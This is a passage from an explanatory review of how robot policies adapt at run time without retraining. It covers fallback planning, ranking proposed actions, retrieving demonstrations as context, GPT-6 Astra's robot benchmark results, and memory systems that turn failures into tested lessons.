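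MotorMind had no training on the simulated tasks, while the version of π0.5 it was compared with did. Under normal conditions, π0.5 did much better, succeeding in 98.3% of attempts. When objects had moved, MotorMind succeeded in 51.7% of attempts and π0.5 in 36.7%. When the task had changed, the figures were 58.3% and 23.3%. But MotorMind was much slower, taking almost four minutes on average for an undisturbed attempt, compared with about six seconds for π0.5.

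The checks can also be wrong. When Li and colleagues asked the model that ran the robot whether a subgoal was complete, it answered 65% of 80 test questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra answered 82.5% correctly but took an average of 8.7 seconds per question across the whole test. Most of MotorMind's remaining errors were wrong targets and premature claims of success. If the model mistakes a failed grasp for a successful one, the robot may carry an empty gripper to the table and open it there, and a second plan based on the same mistake will also fail.

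### Preparing a fallback in advance

A flying drone often can't wait nine seconds for an answer the way a robot clearing a table can. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents FORTRESS, a system that does the slow reasoning in advance. During normal operation, it occasionally uses large models to identify places where the robot could retreat and to anticipate what could go wrong. When a monitor raises an alarm, a much faster planner computes a path to one of those places, avoiding regions that are dangerous because of what they contain, even if they are physically clear.

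FORTRESS judged safety more accurately than slow reasoning models prompted on the spot, both on synthetic tests and on data from a four-legged ANYmal robot. It also improved safety and planning for city navigation, in simulation and on a real drone. With this approach, engineers don't need to write a fixed emergency manoeuvre for every hazard.

A fallback protects the robot and the people around it, and it is the right response to many failures, but it doesn't finish the task. A household arm, for example, might put a glass down on the nearest clear surface and move away. The fallback also depends on the monitor, because the planner starts only after the monitor raises an alarm.

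### Choosing among the policy's own proposals

Since a policy that generates actions from random noise can propose several chunks for the same observation, recovery software can request K of them, score each one, and let the robot execute the best:

a* = the chunk aₖ with the highest score(o, aₖ), for k = 1, …, K.

The methods differ mainly in how they calculate the score. *Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025) mentions two methods that leave the policy unchanged. V-GPS uses a value function, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring and is learned from large existing datasets. FOREWARN predicts what would happen after each proposal and uses a vision-language model to choose between the outcomes.

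There is a simple limit on what this can achieve. Suppose each proposal is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the score always identifies a right one if there is one. The robot then succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Ten proposals raise the success rate from 20% to 89% when p = 0.2, and from 1% to about 10% when p = 0.01. When p = 0, adding proposals doesn't help. The push-latch drawer is close to this case, because even perfect scoring can only select the best pull. Real proposals also tend to resemble one another, so the gains will usually be smaller than the formula predicts.

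Xu and colleagues' method also ranks proposals, and their results are consistent with this limit. When they moved the target 10 centimetres in one direction, the method raised π0's successes from 3 to 8 out of 20 attempts, and in another direction from 4 to 10. At 15 centimetres, successes rose only from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 2. The software still had the target's location, so a likely explanation is that the policy hardly ever proposed a suitable motion. But they didn't count suitable proposals, and the new starting points may instead have been too close to the old ones.

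A robot can get better proposals by drawing them from more than one policy. On a task in which the robot stacks rolls of tape, choosing from the combined proposals of π0 and π0.5 gave 89% success, compared with 86% and 82% when each policy was used alone with the same recovery method. A 3-point difference over 100 attempts is only weak evidence that combining policies helps. Combining them would also not help with the latch if both had learned only to pull.

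Even when one of the proposals is right, another may score higher. Predicted outcomes often come from an action-conditioned world model, which uses the current image and a planned series of movements to generate a video of what should follow. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such videos with what a real robot did after the same start and the same movements. In one example, the robot failed to grasp a piece of fruit, but the model's video showed a successful grasp.

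This is a serious error for a method that ranks actions, because the failed grasp would look as good as a successful one. It also seems to be common. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026), a blog post based on press coverage of the benchmark, reports that seven leading models regularly make such errors. By that account, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the robot's arm but 45.4 for the object it was handling. O'Shei suggests that the models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, in which an object nearly always moves with the gripper that closes on it. If so, world models share a weakness with the policies they are supposed to check.

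None of this shows that FOREWARN itself makes such errors. But a predicted success shouldn't replace a look at the gripper after the grasp.

### Giving the policy a familiar observation

Sometimes a policy has learned the right motion but doesn't produce it because the object looks unfamiliar. A robot that can put a pen in a mug may fail with a pencil, even though the same movements would work. When the robot encounters a pencil, Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy's method gives the policy stored observations of a pen instead.

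Finding the right demonstrations is difficult. When the current image differs too much from the training images, the software asks a person to briefly describe which objects correspond, such as "match pencils with pens". It then selects the image from each demonstration in which the robot's arm was closest to its current pose, outlines the objects in those images, and ranks the images by how well the pen's outline overlaps with the pencil's.

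Next, the software checks whether the best matches lead to the same behaviour. It groups the actions that the policy would take for them and calculates the entropy over the groups. If some matches lead to one way of dropping the object in the mug and some to another, the entropy is high, and the software asks the person for a more specific description. Once the matches lead to the same behaviour, the software averages the policy's internal representations of the best matches, and the policy computes its next action from that average.

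Gupta and colleagues tested this on a real arm with ten attempts per condition. In one task, the arm had to sweep organic rubbish in one direction and recyclable rubbish in the other. In the second, it had to put objects in a mug. With unfamiliar objects, including tortilla chips, a battery and a wooden block, the method raised success by 76 percentage points on both tasks. A new background alone made the original policy fail completely on the mug task, and the method raised success there by 90 points.

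The person's description is essential. When the software chose the stored images by visual similarity alone, success was 33–37% with unfamiliar rubbish and zero with unfamiliar objects for the mug. The software can't tell from visual similarity that a tortilla chip is organic waste. It asked for help about five times per attempt with the chips, and nearly four times even with the crumpled paper that the policy had trained on. That is a lot for a household robot, although answering takes less effort than recording new demonstrations.

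The method also works only under narrow conditions. Gupta and colleagues assume that only objects and background colours change, while the layout and the robot stay the same, and that the robot can access its training data during the attempt. Most importantly, they assume that a suitable behaviour already exists. For the push-latch drawer, the closest stored images would show drawers with handles, so the policy would pull with high confidence. A wrong match could be worse than none, because the policy would no longer receive the image showing that the handle is missing.

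### Switching to another behaviour

A robot can also keep a repertoire of complete behaviours and change to another when the current one stops working. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) shows how this lets a six-legged robot cope with a broken leg. Before deployment, the researchers used a simulation to find thousands of different ways of walking and predict how fast each would be. The damaged robot tried a promising gait, measured its speed and used the result to correct the predictions for similar gaits. It usually took less than two minutes to find a gait that worked.

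Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no such trials. A four-legged robot's walking policy receives sensor readings and a few numbers that describe current conditions, such as ground friction or the weight of a load. The robot can't measure these conditions directly, so another network estimates the numbers from the robot's recent commands and movements. Both networks learn in simulation, and their weights stay fixed in deployment. Only the estimate changes, which takes a fraction of a second. But the policy can adjust only to kinds of conditions that the simulation included.

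*Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2026) combines a repertoire of behaviours with quick adjustment. Its method, ROAM, estimates how well each behaviour would do in the current situation, and the robot uses these estimates to choose which one to follow. The robot adapts within a single attempt and without human help. A real four-legged Go1 robot moved forward with roller skates on its feet, and across a range of unfamiliar situations ROAM adapted more than twice as efficiently as existing methods.

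A robot can select a behaviour without changing its weights, but ROAM also adapts the behaviour it selects, most likely through further reinforcement learning during the attempt. If so, the full method is a form of test-time training, and its results don't measure how much selection alone helps.

These walking robots can measure almost continuously whether they are moving forward, so a poor choice soon becomes obvious. A robot arm trying to open a kitchen drawer gets much less feedback, because the drawer stays shut whether the arm pulled too weakly or should have pressed. If the robot has behaviours for both pulling and pressing, it could still try one after the other. But if all its drawer behaviours end in a pull, switching between them will not open a drawer that needs pressing.

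## Can a demonstration given at run time replace training?

A robot that only knows how to open drawers by pulling needs new information to open the push-latch drawer, and a person can supply it by recording how that drawer opens. Engineers would normally train the policy on such recordings, but in-context learning, a form of runtime adaptation, adds the recording to the context c instead. Language models do something similar when a prompt contains a few solved examples.

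Huang and colleagues stress that context can only direct actions the robot can already carry out. A demonstration may make the policy press instead of pull, but that helps little if the policy can't produce a controlled press.

### One fixed demonstration, or new examples at every step

The simplest method keeps one demonstration in the context for the whole attempt. The policy then has to infer which features matter. If a person in a video lifts a mug by the handle and puts it on a tray, the robot could copy the path of the hand, the grip on the handle, or only the mug's final position. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning Made Simple*, call this prompt ambiguity. They trained a policy to follow the type of action, the choice of object, the order of the steps and the grip, and to ignore speed, background and moderate differences in position.

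A policy can learn to ignore the demonstration video, just as it can learn to ignore instructions, if each training scene allows only one sensible task. Li and colleagues therefore built scenes in which several tasks were possible. On seven new simulated tasks, their policy succeeded in 66% of attempts, against 26% for a version without the video. The video helped much less on tasks closer to the training data (72% with it, 62% without). The demonstrator was a simulated robot of the same type, so these tests don't show how well the policy would follow a human hand.

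A retrieval system keeps a library of demonstrations and, before each decision, looks up the recorded moments that best match the current observation. The context changes as the robot moves, and it stays short because it never contains a whole demonstration. *RICL* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieval because an earlier system that retrieved single moments had done better on unfamiliar games and simulated robot tasks than one that received complete demonstrations.

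### How RICL uses stored frames

RICL starts from π0-FAST-DROID, a VLA that represents actions as tokens, much like words. For a new task, a person steers the robot through 20 demonstrations. Each stored frame includes the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the actions that followed. During an attempt, the system repeats these steps:

1. A frozen image model converts the view from the top camera into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images.
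2. The software finds the four stored frames whose embeddings are nearest to it.
3. The policy receives those frames and their actions, nearest first, followed by the current observation.
4. The policy predicts a probability for each possible action token, and the software blends this prediction with the action stored in the nearest frame:

p = e^(−10d) × p(stored) + (1 − e^(−10d)) × p(policy)

Here d is the distance between the current embedding and the nearest stored one, and p(stored) gives the stored action a probability of 1. At d = 0 the robot copies the stored action. At d = 0.1 the stored action has a weight of 37%, and at d = 0.5 its weight is less than 1%.

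An ordinary VLA can't use these extra frames, because nothing in its training linked earlier examples to the next action. Sridhar and colleagues therefore trained the policy further on 400 demonstrations of 20 simple tasks, mostly moving objects around a table. For every recorded moment, the software retrieved four similar moments from other demonstrations of the same task, and the policy learned to predict the action with those examples in its input. The method, RICL ("retraining for in-context learning"), requires this retraining only once, and afterwards the weights can stay fixed for each new task. Some larger models may not need this step. *VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar ability emerged in the commercial model GEN-1.5 from large-scale pretraining.

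Sridhar and colleagues tested RICL ten times on each of eight tasks with unfamiliar objects or motions, such as dragging a squeegee and pushing down a toaster lever.

| Policy | Use of the 20 new demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST-DROID | None | 2.5% |
| RICL | As context | 31.25% |
| π0-FAST-DROID | For fine-tuning | 31.67% |
| RICL | For fine-tuning and as context | 61.67% |

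The similar success rates for context and fine-tuning in the second and third rows aren't directly comparable, because the researchers didn't test the fine-tuned policies on the two tasks beside a kitchen sink. The percentages for those policies come from 60 attempts instead of 80. On the one task where the researchers varied the number of demonstrations, RICL came closer to the fine-tuned policy as the number grew but stayed behind it. The more important result is in the last row, where using the same 20 demonstrations both as context and for fine-tuning roughly doubled the success rate, so context and training can complement each other.

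RICL was better at getting the robot to the right object than at completing the task. It reached an intermediate stage of the task in up to 83.75% of attempts, compared with 21.25% for the original policy. In one task, the demonstrators moved a plate for steaming rice cakes by putting the gripper into the plate's hollows, but the robot sometimes pushed the plate from the side with a closed gripper. It used the examples to identify which object to move, but the motion came from its earlier training.

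RICL's search takes less than a millisecond, and an attempt takes about a third longer than with the original policy. With only five demonstrations, the robot began to behave like the original policy again, so a user has to record at least ten. RICL also fails when the camera or scene changes substantially between the demonstrations and the attempt, and it doesn't teach motions far from those the policy already knows, such as a forehand with a tennis racket. The robot might learn to operate a push latch, since it did learn to press the toaster lever, which appears only occasionally in the original training data.

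### When the robot leaves the recorded path

Retrieval depends on the current image, and a robot that has made a mistake sees images unlike those in the demonstrations. Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *When Does Retrieval Help?*, training a RICL policy on 20 LIBERO tasks and testing it on 25 others, with 250 attempts for each way of choosing examples. The library held 20 demonstrations of each test task, so examples of the right task were always available, mixed with examples of the 24 others.

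| How the software chose the four examples | Success rate | Examples from the right task, in states from expert demonstrations | Examples from the right task, in states the robot reached itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 40.0% | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| Camera image and arm position | 36.8% | 87.9% | 48.9% |
| The policy's own internal features | 40.4% | 83.1% | 38.7% |
| At random | 26.0% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

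With image retrieval, an average of about 3.5 of the four examples came from the right task when the images came from an expert's demonstration, but only about two did when the robot was acting by itself.

The search always returns the four nearest frames, however far away they are. While the robot follows a recorded path, those frames usually show the right task at almost the right moment. After a small error, the gripper may be somewhere no demonstrator took it, and the nearest frame may come from another task. The policy then bases its next action on a poor example, so errors can accumulate as they do in behavioural cloning. Storing demonstrations in a library instead of learning them in the weights doesn't prevent this, and neither does adding more demonstrations without mistakes.

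However, the drop in matches doesn't prove that wrong examples cause the failures, because a robot that is already stuck will also produce many strange images. Examples from another task can even be useful. When the robot had to turn on a stove, the software mostly retrieved demonstrations of turning on the stove and putting a frying pan on it, and the robot succeeded every time. Searching with the policy's own features gave the fewest correct matches of the three search methods but the highest success rate, though the differences in success rate could easily be due to chance.

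The advantage of image retrieval over random retrieval is less certain than the averages suggest. It varied so much between tasks that the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 28.8 percentage points. Liu and colleagues kept only tasks in which image retrieval had succeeded at least once in ten preliminary attempts, which may favour that method. They also left out RICL's blending step.

More importantly, they didn't test the policy without any retrieved examples. Random retrieval is a poor substitute, because irrelevant examples could distract the policy and make the benefit of good ones look larger. The starting model had also already learned from LIBERO data, so it may have been able to do some of the tasks unaided. Macesanu and colleagues did run this comparison, on a different selection of 30 LIBERO tasks. A π0-FAST policy succeeded in 21.5% of attempts without retrieved examples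 and 32.6% with RICL, so retrieved examples can help.

### Matching progress as well as appearance

An image of a closed drawer doesn't show whether the robot is about to open it or has just shut it. Macesanu and colleagues therefore built VICTR, which chooses examples by how far the task has progressed.

In VICTR, the user records ten demonstrations of the new task, and the shortest serves as a fixed reference for measuring progress. A separate network receives the reference, the instruction and the current observation, and estimates how far the task has progressed as a number v between 0 and 1. It also estimates progress vᵢ for every stored chunk i of the ten demonstrations. At every step, the software picks the chunk with the smallest |v − vᵢ| and gives it to a version of π0.5 that has learned to use such examples.

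On eight real tasks that were absent from the training data, with ten attempts each, π0.5 succeeded in 6.2% of attempts without context, 15.0% with image retrieval and 23.8% with VICTR. The difference between VICTR and no context is unlikely to be due to chance. VICTR produced seven more successes than image retrieval in 80 attempts, which could be chance, although the robot also got further through the tasks on average with VICTR (55.5% of the way, compared with 42.1%).

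The progress estimate can also be wrong. When Macesanu and colleagues replaced their network with other progress estimators and kept the policy the same, average progress on four of the new tasks fell from 62.7% to at most 29.2%. More context isn't always better. In their simulated tests, π0.5 succeeded in 37.8% of attempts without context, 45.9% with one VICTR example and 39.7% with four. RICL's blending step, which had slightly helped the older π0-FAST, reduced π0.5's success rate to 26.2%, likely because the stored action is directed at where the object was in the demonstration.

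Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICI-VLA*, align examples more finely. They cut about 11,200 recordings into 139,659 short examples of single subtasks, such as pushing a drawer shut. They then trained the search model to rank examples higher if they share the same kind of subtask and a similar gripper path. They compared paths using dynamic time warping, which matches two paths point by point even if one movement is slower. During an attempt the correct path is unknown, so the search model selects examples using the images, the instruction and the robot's state.

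Even with well-matched examples, the policy succeeded in only 71.5% of attempts on LIBERO when it had ordinary training. VLA-0, a closely related policy that uses no examples, has a published score of 94.5%. Yang and colleagues suspected that the policy was continuing sequences of numbers instead of responding to the scene. They hid some of the action values during training to discourage this, and success rose to 97.7%. On RoboTwin 2.0, a harder simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the same change raised success from 10.7% to 60.4%.

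These scores are weak evidence of adaptation to new tasks, because the benchmark tasks can also occur in the training data and the library. The real-robot tests are more informative. Over 1,000 attempts with new objects, layouts and instructions, ICI-VLA succeeded in 83.2%, compared with 66.4% for π0. But the library already contained demonstrations of grasping, drawer use and sorting, so the kinds of task were familiar. And Yang and colleagues measured the accuracy of their search only on recorded demonstrations, where Liu and colleagues' searches looked best.

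### A general model with a video in its prompt

Policies like RICL need special training to use examples, but general-purpose models already learn from examples in their prompts. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this ability carries over to robots. Its system, GPT-Policy, selects at most 24 key moments from a demonstration and gives GPT-6 Astra images of them, along with the instruction and current camera views. Astra outputs a target position for the gripper. Ordinary control software calculates the joint movements, carries them out and returns new images.

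Cheng and colleagues tested four real tasks with and without a demonstration, making three attempts per condition. The average times include failed attempts.

| Task | No demonstration | Video | Video with recorded robot movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a towel | 0 of 3 (24.6 min) | 2 of 3 (18.9 min) | Not tested |
| Pick up a notebook | 0 of 3 (24.6 min) | 2 of 3 (16.1 min) | Not tested |
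| Unscrew a bottle cap | 0 of 3 (16.1 min) | 2 of 3 (15.2 min) | 3 of 3 (17.9 min) |
| Remove and reinsert a plug | 0 of 3 (5.3 min) | 0 of 3 (7.9 min) | 2 of 3 or 0 of 3 (10.8 min) |

The paper gives two different results for the plug with recorded movements, 2 of 3 in its table and 0 of 3 in its text, so this result can't support any conclusion. The videos for the towel and the notebook show a person's hands, and the other two show a robot.

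Three attempts per condition is a very small sample. If the video made no difference and two of the six attempts succeeded, both successes would fall in the video condition one time in five. But this happened in three separate tasks, which would have a probability of (1/5)³, or 0.8%, if the video had no effect. The video therefore probably helped, although the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

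Astra also succeeded in all three attempts at each of six other tasks. In two tasks it received an image of the desired arrangement, in two it had a record of its own earlier steps, and in two a person pointed at objects or played noughts and crosses with it. Cheng and colleagues do not report success rates without this context, so it is unclear how much the context contributed.

Speed is a serious problem. With the video, picking up the towel took an average of 77 decisions, at about 15 seconds each including the movement. Even putting a lemon on a plate, the fastest of the tasks that always succeeded, took eight minutes. The two arms also collided repeatedly because the path-planning software doesn't check for collisions.

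Demonstrations helped much less in a small trial by Macesanu and colleagues. Astra put a square on a peg in one of five attempts, both with ten demonstrations and with none. It never sorted a set of items into containers, with or without demonstrations. Astra identified the right objects and the goal, but it chose poor grasps and misjudged heights. Macesanu and colleagues suspect that demonstrations add little because Astra already works out what an unfamiliar task requires. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a demonstration can still help when it shows a useful way to grip something, such as a towel.

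### Astra on RoboDojo

RoboDojo, the benchmark that Astra briefly led, contains 42 simulated tasks in five groups. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranks Astra first among 43 systems, based on the public results of 10 September 2026. The table compares Astra's success rates with those of the next two systems.

| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
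| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

Astra's lead comes from the open tasks, which set goals that are absent from the benchmark's training data, although the necessary skills appear there in other contexts (*RoboDojo*, 2026). Without these tasks, DM0.5 would average 23.7% and Astra 20.4%. In precision tasks, where a small error can prevent an insertion, specialised policies did several times better than Astra. The low averages show that every system is far from reliable, even in simulation.

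General models are improving quickly, though. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts on the same benchmark. Anthropic also found large gains between generations when it tested general models on several kinds of robot, but none of the models could control a humanoid without a pretrained policy.

*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes another set-up for Astra, called PyRUA-Lean. It raises success at stacking blocks according to an instruction from 40% with direct control to 100%, and success at picking objects from a moving conveyor from 4% to 34%. Some of Astra's failures under direct control therefore reflect how engineers connected the model to the robot, as well as the model itself.

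A specialised policy can also generate most of the robot's movements. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compares two ways of using Astra on ten RoboDojo tasks, with a score that gives partial credit for unfinished work. Astra scored 37.8 when it controlled the robot directly. When π0.5 proposed each movement and Astra accepted or corrected it, the score was 62.6, and 86% of the executed steps came from π0.5. Judging by its published results, π0.5 alone would score about 24 on these tasks. π0.5 had been fine-tuned on the benchmark's tasks, so the best result combined retraining with correction at run time.

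Roboticists disagree about how long this division of labour will last. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could plausibly handle both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over, because it is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot. A robot that depended on it would need a small local model for when the internet connection failed. Haoxiang You of Yale said that Astra is "not very useful" for now, but that its abilities have shocked people in the field. The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra supports Zhang's view of where the models are heading. However, Astra still takes minutes to pick up a towel, which supports Shen's doubts about using it in a household robot today.

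## Can a robot learn from its own failures without retraining?

A robot can sometimes learn how the push-latch drawer opens from its own failures, without a person showing it. A failed pull shows that pulling doesn't move this drawer. To use that information without changing the weights, the robot's software has to record what happened, explain it, turn the explanation into a lesson, and add the lesson to the context the next time the robot plans. Any of these steps can go wrong, and a wrong lesson can make later attempts fail too.

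### A bowl with an apple inside

Qu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatist Robot*, built such a system, PragmaBot, for a four-legged robot with an arm. GPT-4o plans by choosing among three skills (picking, placing and pushing), and other software carries them out. When the researchers told the robot to collect a bowl with an apple in it, the attempt went like this:

1. The planner chose to pick up the bowl, and the apple fell out as the arm moved it.
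2. GPT-4o compared images from before and after the action. It judged whether the action had worked and whether the task was complete, and described what had changed.
3. The software added the action and this feedback to a short-term memory, which the planner receives at every step.
4. Before choosing again, the planner wrote down a likely cause of the failure and a better plan, which was to put the apple on the table first and then pick up the bowl.

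Researchers call the fourth step reflection. When allowed two tries, PragmaBot collected the bowl in 83% of tests, compared with 33% for a planner that received only the current image and the instruction. Across four such tasks, the average success rate rose from 35% to 84%. In another task, the gripper couldn't push a small sweet properly, so the planner switched to pushing it with a sponge. An operator could reset the scene after a failed action disturbed it, but a robot alone in a kitchen would have to recover by itself, for example by retrieving an apple from the floor.

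The short-term memory is cleared when the task ends, so PragmaBot also has a long-term memory. After a completed task, GPT-4o summarises what the robot learned, and the software files the summary under the instruction and a description of the starting scene. At the start of a new task, the software finds the entries with the most similar descriptions and gives them to the planner. With this memory, the robot collected the bowl on the first try in 83% of tests, compared with 17% for an earlier planner without one. The robot also applied the lesson to a milk carton with an apple on top. Over 12 scenarios, eight of them new, first-try success rose from 22% to 80%.

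Each scenario had only five to ten tests, so 83% for the bowl means five successes in six tests. But success was higher in all 12 scenarios, which would almost never happen by chance. Some of the difference may come from other features of the two planners.

PragmaBot's memory stores only completed tasks. If the robot never opened the push-latch drawer, it would start the next attempt with no record of the failed pulls. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents with frozen weights that can store only a warning about what to avoid when they fail without finding a solution. This limit is sensible because a failed pull is evidence against pulling, but not evidence that pressing will work.

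### How PhysMem tests a lesson

PragmaBot stores a lesson after one success. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMem*, require more evidence. In their system, a vision-language model with fixed weights makes decisions such as which brick to insert next, and ordinary control software carries them out. Memory works as follows:

1. **Record.** After each action, the software stores the image, the action, the task, a short description of the situation in words, and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).
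2. **Measure surprise.** The software checks the outcome against the principles that the planner was using, and calculates ρ = (principles that agree with the outcome) / (principles in use). If ρ = 1, the outcome reinforces them. If ρ is lower, the outcome is a surprise, and the software looks for new explanations.
3. **Propose hypotheses.** The software groups records of similar situations. For each group of at least two, another model writes up to three hypotheses. The main types are AVOID ("don't do X when Y"), PREFER ("do X when Y") and SEQUENCE ("do X before Y").
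4. **Test them.** Later attempts provide the tests. Let q be the success rate of the actions that match a hypothesis. The hypothesis gains 0.1 × q in confidence if q is at least 0.7, loses 0.1 × (1 − q) if q is at most 0.3, and otherwise moves by only 0.02.
5. **Promote.** A hypothesis becomes a principle when its confidence reaches 0.8, at least three attempts support it, and at least 85% of the relevant attempts agree with it. The software then folds the supporting records into the principle to save space.
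6. **Remove.** The software deletes a hypothesis if its confidence falls to 0.3 and at least two attempts contradict it. A principle's score also shrinks by 0.5% per attempt unless new outcomes reinforce it, so it halves after about 138 attempts.

A hypothesis that starts at a confidence of 0.58 needs three fully supporting updates to rise above 0.8, and three fully contradicting ones to fall below 0.3. After a single contradiction, it needs at least six supporting attempts, because five supporting attempts out of six is only 83%.

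The fourth step uses the outcome of the action instead of the outcome of the whole task. If a robot presses a drawer open and then drops the cutlery, the task has failed, but the lesson about pressing was right. A test based on the whole task would count against that lesson.

The planner receives up to five principles, along with current hypotheses labeled as still under test. These hypotheses can therefore influence the robot, which is partly how they get tested.

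### Bricks that block one another

Li and colleagues compared PhysMem with other ways of using past experience on a simulated task in which a robot inserts coloured bricks into a board. One brick can block another's slot, so the order matters. The same model, Gemini 3 Flash, planned in every condition.

| What the planner receives from earlier attempts | 2–3 bricks | 4–5 bricks | 6–8 bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
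| Nothing | 83% | 53% | 28% |
| The most similar raw records | 48% | 23% | 8% |
| Raw records that a model judged relevant | 85% | 53% | 19% |
| The full history | 69% | 35% | 13% |
| Free-form written reflections | 86% | 61% | 31% |
| PhysMem's verified principles | 89% | 76% | 39% |

Each figure comes from 100 attempts. With four or five bricks, PhysMem's lead of 15 percentage points over free-form reflection has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 28 points, so it is probably real but may be small. Its 8-point lead with six to eight bricks could be due to chance. The harm from raw retrieval is much clearer. With four or five bricks, it lowered the success rate by 30 points compared with no memory, with an interval of 17 to 43 points.

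When Li and colleagues removed only the verification step, PhysMem still succeeded in 64% of attempts with four or five bricks, so most of the difference between 23% and 76% comes from turning records into general rules. Verification seems to add about 12 points, both in this test and on the hardest tasks. Either result alone could conceivably be due to chance, but the two together probably aren't.

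Raw records of past attempts do harm because two scenes can look alike but need different actions. An old record may show that inserting the yellow brick worked, but repeating that action will fail if another brick now blocks the slot.

A written rule can be wrong for a similar reason. In one run, four attempts to insert a blue brick failed because a green brick was in the way. A red brick was also on the table, and the model proposed the rule "avoid inserting blue before red" with a confidence of 0.70. Later the blue brick went in while the red one was still on the table, and after eight attempts the software deleted the rule. This is causal confusion, as with the car and its dashboard light. The software could test and delete this mistake because it was written as a sentence, whereas a trained policy stores such a mistake somewhere in millions of weights.

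Such mistakes are common. Across all of PhysMem's tasks, later evidence refuted nearly a third of the hypotheses (87 of 281), although each had seemed plausible when the model wrote it.

### When the ball changes

Even a well-tested principle holds only under conditions like those it was tested in. In one of PhysMem's real-robot tasks, an arm pushes a toy football past obstacles to a target, and the planner chooses the direction and speed of each push. Over a run of attempts, the score reached 14.7 with memory and 0.7 without. Li and colleagues then replaced the football with a tennis ball, which has more friction, and a textured plastic ball, which has less.

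| Old principles | New learning during the test | Successes with new balls | Successes with new stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| No | Yes | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Yes | No | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The old principles alone didn't help with the new balls, because rules about speed depend on how a ball rolls. They helped more in a task where the robot stacks stones, because a large, rough stone is still a good choice for the bottom. A rise from one success to four in ten attempts could easily be chance. However, the average score with the new balls also rose, from 1.6 to 7.1. Over the two tasks in the table and a third, packing parts, the full system succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 5 of 30 without principles or learning.

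### Twelve tasks with GPT-6 Astra

PhysMem's planner makes only high-level choices, whereas in *Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra chose the individual movements of a real two-armed robot. The 12 tasks included picking up a key, standing up a bottle, moving bread with tongs and finding a sheet of stickers in a set of drawers. Astra had three attempts at each task, with at most 100 decisions per attempt. The researchers tested it in three conditions.

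In the first condition, Astra received only the current images, the robot's state and the task. In the second, it also received its interaction history: earlier observations, its actions, notes on what each action was for, and the outcomes. The third condition was the full system, LEXP, which adds a planner and an experience module. The planner divides the task into subtasks and suggests a method for the current one. The experience module stores lessons, compares them with what the cameras show, and gives Astra brief advice before each action. Each stored lesson includes the conditions under which it applies, the supporting evidence, its limits, and any explanations the evidence couldn't rule out.

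| Condition | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 2 of 36 | 5.6% | 2–18% |
| With interaction history | 19 of 36 | 52.8% | 37–68% |
| LEXP (history, planner and lessons) | 23 of 36 | 63.9% | 48–78% |

The history raised success by 47 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 63 points. LEXP added another 11 points, but the interval runs from −11 to 32, so these trials don't show whether the planner and the lessons help. The intervals treat all 36 attempts as independent, which is a simplification because each task contributes three.

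The clear result is therefore that memory helps within a single attempt. An image of an empty gripper beside a key doesn't show whether Astra has already tried to grasp the key, or where it missed. A history of the attempt lets Astra correct its last movement. This is a more modest form of learning than remembering a lesson from one day to the next.

Zeng and colleagues also tested LEXP with parts removed on three tasks. The full system succeeded in seven of nine attempts, compared with four without the planner and three without stored lessons. History alone also succeeded in three. The interval for the difference in success rate is about −1 to 71 percentage points for stored lessons and −10 to 63 for the planner. LEXP's entire net gain over history alone came from these three tasks, since LEXP and history alone had the same total on the other nine. The choice of tasks may therefore exaggerate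 how much each part contributes.

In one series of attempts, a stored lesson seemed to help Astra respond sooner to a problem. While moving bread with tongs, Astra couldn't see the tips. In the first attempt, it turned the tongs for a better view only after 333 seconds. The experience module stored the idea of checking the tips, and in the next two attempts Astra moved the free arm's camera to look at them after 88 and 83 seconds. There was no comparison series without the lesson, so some of the improvement may be luck.

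### Not every model benefits

Zeng and colleagues gave two other general models the same kind of history. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 succeeded in 11 of 36 attempts (95% interval 18–47%), and OpenAI's older Sol 5.6 succeeded in none (0–10%). Opus did better than Sol by more than chance would explain. Astra's lead over Opus is less certain, with an interval from just below zero to 42 percentage points. Opus also found the stickers in two of three attempts, while Astra with history found them in none.

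On three tasks with small objects, the researchers tested every model with and without history.

| Model | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Sol 5.6 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

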